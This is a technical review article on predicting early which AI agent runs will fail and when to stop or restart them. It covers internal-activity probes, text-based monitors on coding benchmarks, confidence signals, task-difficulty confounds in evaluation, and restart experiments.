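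The usual response to an alarm is to stop the run and perhaps start again. Stopping takes no time, so the alarm needs no minimum lead time, but an earlier alarm saves more computation. The savings can be large because an agent rereads the history of the run at each step. If every step adds the same amount of text, the number of tokens processed up to step k is proportional to k(k + 1)/2. Stopping a 100-step run at step 50 then saves about 75 percent of the tokens that the full run would process. But a false alarm discards a run that would have solved the task.

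### Predictions from a model's internal activity

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failures from the values that a model computes internally as it writes. They tested three small models in two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent follows recipes to make a target item, and in WebShop it looks for a product that fits a request. Each model had 800 episodes in each environment, with at most 20 rounds per episode in TextCraft and 10 in WebShop. After each of the first six rounds, a probe (a simple statistical model) used the agent's internal values at the end of its latest action to estimate the probability that the episode would fail.

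The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen failing episode gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. In TextCraft, this area was 0.86 after the first round for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, it rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three for Qwen3-1.7B, while the probe for Llama-3.2-3B became useful only after the second round. Predictors that used external signs, such as error messages and response length, were barely better than guessing in the first round. They became informative around round three or four, when more than a third of the episodes had already ended.

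### Dividing the false alarms among several checks

Because false alarms add up over repeated checks, Ruan and colleagues set one limit for the whole episode, for example that 90 percent of successful episodes must survive all six checks. (They call this share recall, although recall usually means the share of failures caught.)

The cascade divides the permitted losses among the rounds. It tries 46,656 divisions on a set of validation tasks and keeps the one that saves the most tokens while staying within the limit by a small safety margin. The table shows the share of generated tokens saved on other tasks, with a target of keeping 90 percent of the successes.

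| Environment | Model | Best single check | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% |

The cascade saved between 1.5 and 8.8 times as much as the best single check. The largest ratio comes from the case where a single check saved almost nothing, so the absolute savings are a better guide to the cascade's value. Applying the same strictness in every round saved at most 8.3 percent, because it uses up permitted losses in rounds where the probe can't yet separate good episodes from bad ones.

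Achieving these savings meant losing about a tenth of the successes. With a target of 95 percent, the best results in the two environments fell to 45.0 and 41.5 percent. Guaranteeing an even stricter limit takes a lot of data. If a cascade stops none of n new successful episodes, the highest survival rate that can be claimed with 95 percent confidence is 0.05^(1/n). Guaranteeing a survival rate of 99 percent therefore takes at least 299 successful episodes, however good the probe is.

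### Predictions from a coding agent's actions

Many companies don't give access to their models' internal values, so other monitors use only the text of a run. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, FailFast, to monitor agents on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems with tests that check each repair. FailFast reads the problem and the agent's last eight steps.

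FailFast trains its monitor on partial progress as well as the final outcome. The researchers replayed each run's commands, tested the unfinished repair along the way, and trained the monitor to estimate how many of the originally failing tests the agent had fixed. They also trained it to rank successful runs above failed runs of the same task at a similar stage.

The monitor was trained only on runs from one agent, Qwen3.6-27B, but it also worked on three others. With a target of stopping 5 percent of successful runs, it saved between 14.6 and 20.4 percent of all tokens. On Qwen3.6-27B, it saved 20.4 percent, while a rule that only counted steps saved 11.4 percent. More than half of the saving could therefore be achieved just by using the tendency of failing runs to last longer. The monitor raises no alarms in the first 20 steps of a run, which can last 100, because its early scores were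 too noisy.

Stopping more runs and restarting them is worthwhile only if the new attempts recover the successes lost to false alarms. Without a monitor, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6 percent of tasks. Of every 100 runs, a monitor with a 25 percent false-positive rate would stop about 17 that would have succeeded. Restarting the stopped runs from scratch brought the solve rate back to 66.8 percent, so the new attempts made up almost exactly for the false alarms. When the new attempt could inspect and reuse the stopped run's edits, the agent solved 71.8 percent.

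Part of this gain may depend on work the agent did after the alarm. To avoid saving a half-finished repair, Wang and colleagues replayed the recorded run beyond the alarm until the agent had stopped editing for several steps. In live use, the agent would have to keep running and using tokens to make those edits.

### When a cheaper monitor is better

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained somewhat larger monitors that read only the last three actions and their results. The monitors first check a run at step 5, where the area under the ROC curve was 0.64 for GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified. The alarm threshold was set from the highest score in each successful calibration run, with a target of wrongly stopping 5 percent of successful runs.

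On 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the monitor let 99 percent of the successful runs continue but stopped only 6 of 119 failing runs. The cost per solved task fell by 4.5 percent. On 213 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the same threshold stopped 40 of 144 successful runs, a false-positive rate of 28 percent instead of the intended 5 percent.

The cost per solved task on SWE-bench Pro still fell by 24 percent, because spending fell by about 45 percent while the number of solved tasks fell by 28 percent. That is good for an operator who can move on to other tasks, but bad for one who needs these particular tasks solved.

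A more accurate monitor can also waste money. When Claude Opus 5 judged runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, it stopped 32 percent of failures and kept 96 percent of successes, while the small monitor stopped no failures. But Opus cost $127 to run, compared with 44 cents for the small monitor, and raised the cost per solved task by 35 percent.

### Finding the turns that carry evidence

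As with robots, training on final outcomes usually labels many ordinary steps of a failed run as failures. Baidya and colleagues asked three large language models to rate each turn of failed runs from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. Across five datasets, three of them dialogues, only 5 to 11 percent of turns had an average rating of 4 or more. The first such turn came on average 63 percent of the way through runs in AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps, and 69 percent of the way through in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The raters knew how each run ended, so these figures show where a failure becomes apparent in hindsight and don't set a limit on how early it can be predicted.

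Their predictor learns which turns matter through multiple-instance learning, which needs only one label for each run. One neural network gives each turn k a risk score sₖ between 0 and 1, and another gives it a weight πₖ. The weights add up to 1, and the score of the whole run is

r = π₁s₁ + π₂s₂ + … + π_T s_T.

Suppose a run has four turns with risk scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. If the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the run's score is 0.69, and nearly all of it comes from the third turn. Training adjusts both networks until the scores of whole runs match their outcomes. Agents look up documents in both successful and failed runs, so giving those turns a large weight doesn't help. Refused logins that the agent never resolves occur mostly in failed runs, so training raises both their weight and their risk score, even though nobody has marked them as mistakes.

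The weights depend on the whole run, so they can't be computed while the run is in progress. Baidya and colleagues therefore train another network to estimate each weight from the run so far. They combine the largest weighted scores with an ordinary prefix-based prediction, which reacts earlier but is less accurate. With the same alarm rule, this raised the highest accuracy from 74.8 to 76.8 percent in AppWorld and from 92.5 to 94.6 percent in ALFWorld. The gains are small and the confidence intervals overlap.

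### Confidence that becomes informative at the end

An agent could also report its own uncertainty. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Last Step Matters* with five models, the largest with a trillion parameters, on difficult questions that required web research. The agents stated their confidence at every step, and the researchers also calculated several measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the models assigned to their words.

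At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure averaged above 0.60, and even at 90 percent of the run all were below 0.70. Combining the measures didn't help.

Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction, since confidence in a lead that the agent later abandons reveals little about its final answer. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, agents announced a change, such as trying a different approach, in 87 percent of runs and an average of 8.5 times per run. In runs by GLM-4.7 on questions of medium difficulty, the area rose from 0.54 just before the last change of direction to 0.82 five steps after it. It also rose on easy and hard questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the pattern. But the steps after the last change also come later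 in the run, so the agent may simply have gathered more evidence by then.

In the main experiment, the researchers asked how likely the next step was to find useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. That wording could have made the early results look worse, but when they asked one model whether its current path would lead to the correct answer, confidence again became informative only near the end.

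Waiting until the end can be a good policy for such tasks. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, some agents paused to reconsider when their confidence dropped, while others finished and started again if their final confidence was low. For a similar number of steps, the second approach gave more correct answers with both models and on all three sets of questions.

### Do the results conflict?

*Doomed from the Start* and *Last Step Matters* test different signals on different tasks, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. The choice of signal mattered even within the same runs. Halfway through GLM-4.7's runs on BrowseComp, an outside model that looked for repeated failed searches reached an area of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. In the TextCraft and WebShop experiments, internal values predicted failures earlier than outside signs did.

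How well early confidence predicts failure also depends on the task. GLM-4.7's confidence halfway through a run had an area of 0.72 on TerminalBench 2.0, where agents work on a computer's command line, but averaged 0.59 across the three sets of research questions. An early mistake on the command line may persist because commands can change files, whereas an agent that has searched for the wrong name can search for another. Agents announced a change of direction in half of the TerminalBench runs, compared with 87 percent on BrowseComp.

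Episodes differ in length, which makes "early" hard to compare across tasks. More than a third of the TextCraft and WebShop episodes ended within two rounds, while the BrowseComp runs averaged 32 steps. A prediction after the second round can therefore come at the end of one episode and near the start of another. FailFast can first raise an alarm after 20 steps, which would be too late for any TextCraft episode.

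These differences could explain most of the apparent conflict, but none of the experiments tested this directly by applying the internal probes to long research tasks. High early scores could also arise because the predictor detects which tasks are hard.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

Suppose an agent attempts two software problems ten times each, and solves the first problem nine times and the second once. A predictor could ignore the runs and give every attempt at the first problem a 10 percent chance of failure and every attempt at the second a 90 percent chance. Its area under the ROC curve would be 0.90, but it couldn't predict which attempts at the same problem would fail. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, take this example from real runs.

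The usual area pools all tasks and compares every failed run with every successful one. If w is the share of these pairs in which the same model attempted the same task, then

A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_across,

where A_within is the area for those pairs and A_across the area for all the others. In the collections of runs that the researchers studied, w was at most 0.00068. Replacing a monitor that only guesses within each task by a perfect one would therefore raise the pooled area by at most 0.0003 if nothing else changed. The standard measure is almost blind to the ability that a decision about a particular run needs.

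The table gives results for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama models. The last row is for a predictor that uses only how often the same model failed at the same task.

| Turns observed | Pooled area | Area within the same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Guessing gives an area of 0.5. After five turns, the pooled area was 0.19 above that and the area within tasks only 0.04 above, so roughly three quarters of the apparent skill came from telling tasks or models apart. After 20 turns, the share was about 40 percent. These shares are only a rough guide because the two areas average over different pairs. In 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the pooled area was about 0.67 between 2 and 20 turns, but the area within tasks never exceeded 0.50, so essentially all the apparent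 skill came from differences between tasks.

The published monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested did no better early on. One, EarlyEval, reached a pooled area of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, using only information about the task. Across 17 models in another collection, prediction within tasks worked best for the weakest model, with an area of 0.83, and failed for the two strongest, with 0.44 and 0.49. This pattern suggests that early prediction may become harder as agents improve, although the models also differed in other ways.

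Probes of two models' internal values did not solve the problem either, averaging an area under the curve of 0.51 within software tasks during the first ten turns. Ruan and colleagues used different models and tasks, so this result doesn't settle what their probes measured. They tested each probe only on tasks it had not trained on, so it could not rely on memorised tasks, but it could still have learned that long recipes are hard. Their data include four or eight episodes of each task, enough to compare good and bad episodes of the same task directly.

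FailFast more plausibly recognises failing runs, because its training included comparisons between runs of the same task and its alarms come after step 20, when differences between those runs are easier to detect. Its reported savings still combine both kinds of skill. Liang and colleagues recorded only one run per task for each agent, so their results can't separate the two.

### When recognising a hard task helps

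Suppose an agent solves a task in one attempt out of ten and nothing in its first steps shows which attempt will succeed. A predictor that recognises the task gives every attempt a 90 percent chance of failure. Restarting is pointless, because the new attempt also has a 10 percent chance of success and the work already done is lost. Giving the task to a stronger model or a person may help, as may skipping it if the budget is limited and other tasks are waiting. The operator can make these routing decisions before the agent starts.

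Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the value of routing by replaying recorded attempts at 500 software tasks. With a budget of two million tokens, giving each task a turn solved 53 tasks. Choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success per token solved 162, close to the 173 solved by a planner given the true success rates. The estimates started from another model's results on the same tasks, and the token counts came from the complete records, so the gain on new tasks will probably be smaller.

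They also tested routing combined with a monitor that could stop runs after five turns, using a second model's attempts. The monitor brought no measurable gain. With artificial monitors of known accuracy, stopping helped only once the area within tasks reached about 0.84 for a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 for five million. The real early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

These requirements apply when the operator wants to solve as many tasks as possible from a large pool. An operator who has to attempt every task once can still save tokens by stopping runs on hopeless tasks, whether the monitor's predictions depend on the task or on the particular run. But if they depend only on the task, the operator would save more by not starting the run.

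### Measuring the chance of success at each step

Starting over makes sense when a new attempt has a better chance of succeeding than the current one. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured both chances by restarting coding agents from intermediate states. They ran Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none. The researchers took failed runs from the 21 tasks with two to six successes, where the agent could succeed but often didn't.

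For each failed run, they reran the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and checked that the results matched the record. They then let the agent continue eight times from each of a set of regularly spaced steps, with only the steps it had left. Where the success rate fell sharply between two points, they tested the steps in between. This took an average of 331 continuations per run and produced curves for 47 failed runs, showing how the chance of success changed during each run. The same procedure with a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, produced 60 more curves.

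They place the point of no return at the first step after which the chance of success stays below 15 percent, with 95 percent confidence at each point tested. Reaching that confidence requires 24 continuations without a success. The point applies only to that agent and the steps it has left, and a stronger agent or a person might still succeed from there.

The largest drop in the stronger agent's chance of success typically came 28 percent of the way through the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit. In one of these, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and after it none of 32 did. But in 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over many steps.

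Language models that judged the written record rarely found these points. Shen and colleagues asked four of them to mark the first mistake in each of the 47 failed runs and in 10 successful ones. Two of the judges were closely related models and nearly always agreed. No other pair agreed in more than 21 of the 57 cases. The measured chance of success did not fall at 66 percent of the marked steps. The two related judges also marked a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs.

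Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the measurements. Many comparisons used 16 continuations from before the marked step and 16 from after it. If the true chance of success fell from 50 to 40 percent, such a test would show no fall about a third of the time. In simulations, the full procedure identified the exact step with the largest drop only 28 percent of the time. Estimates of the point of no return are more reliable because they don't depend on choosing between several small drops.

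The curves also show that, on the affected tasks, restarting as soon as a new attempt was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than the current one would raise the success rate from 44 to 57 percent. This assumes that the rule never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. If the rule applied to all 21 tasks, the gain over the full set of 150 would be about 2 percentage points. Restarting at the steps the judges marked would lower the success rate by 3 to 8 points, because the judges often marked failed runs too late and also marked runs that would have succeeded.

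Shen and colleagues then restarted the agent 240 times at the chosen points. It succeeded in 39 percent of these attempts, less than the predicted 45 percent but more than the 26 percent expected if it had continued. The weaker agent would gain less, about 5 percentage points, because it rarely solves a task in the remaining steps.

The best moment to restart was step 7 on average. Restarting every run at step 10 would lower the success rate by 7 points, so a controller has to recognise which runs are going wrong. It would have to do this long before FailFast's first possible alarm, when the monitors tested within single tasks were little better than guessing.
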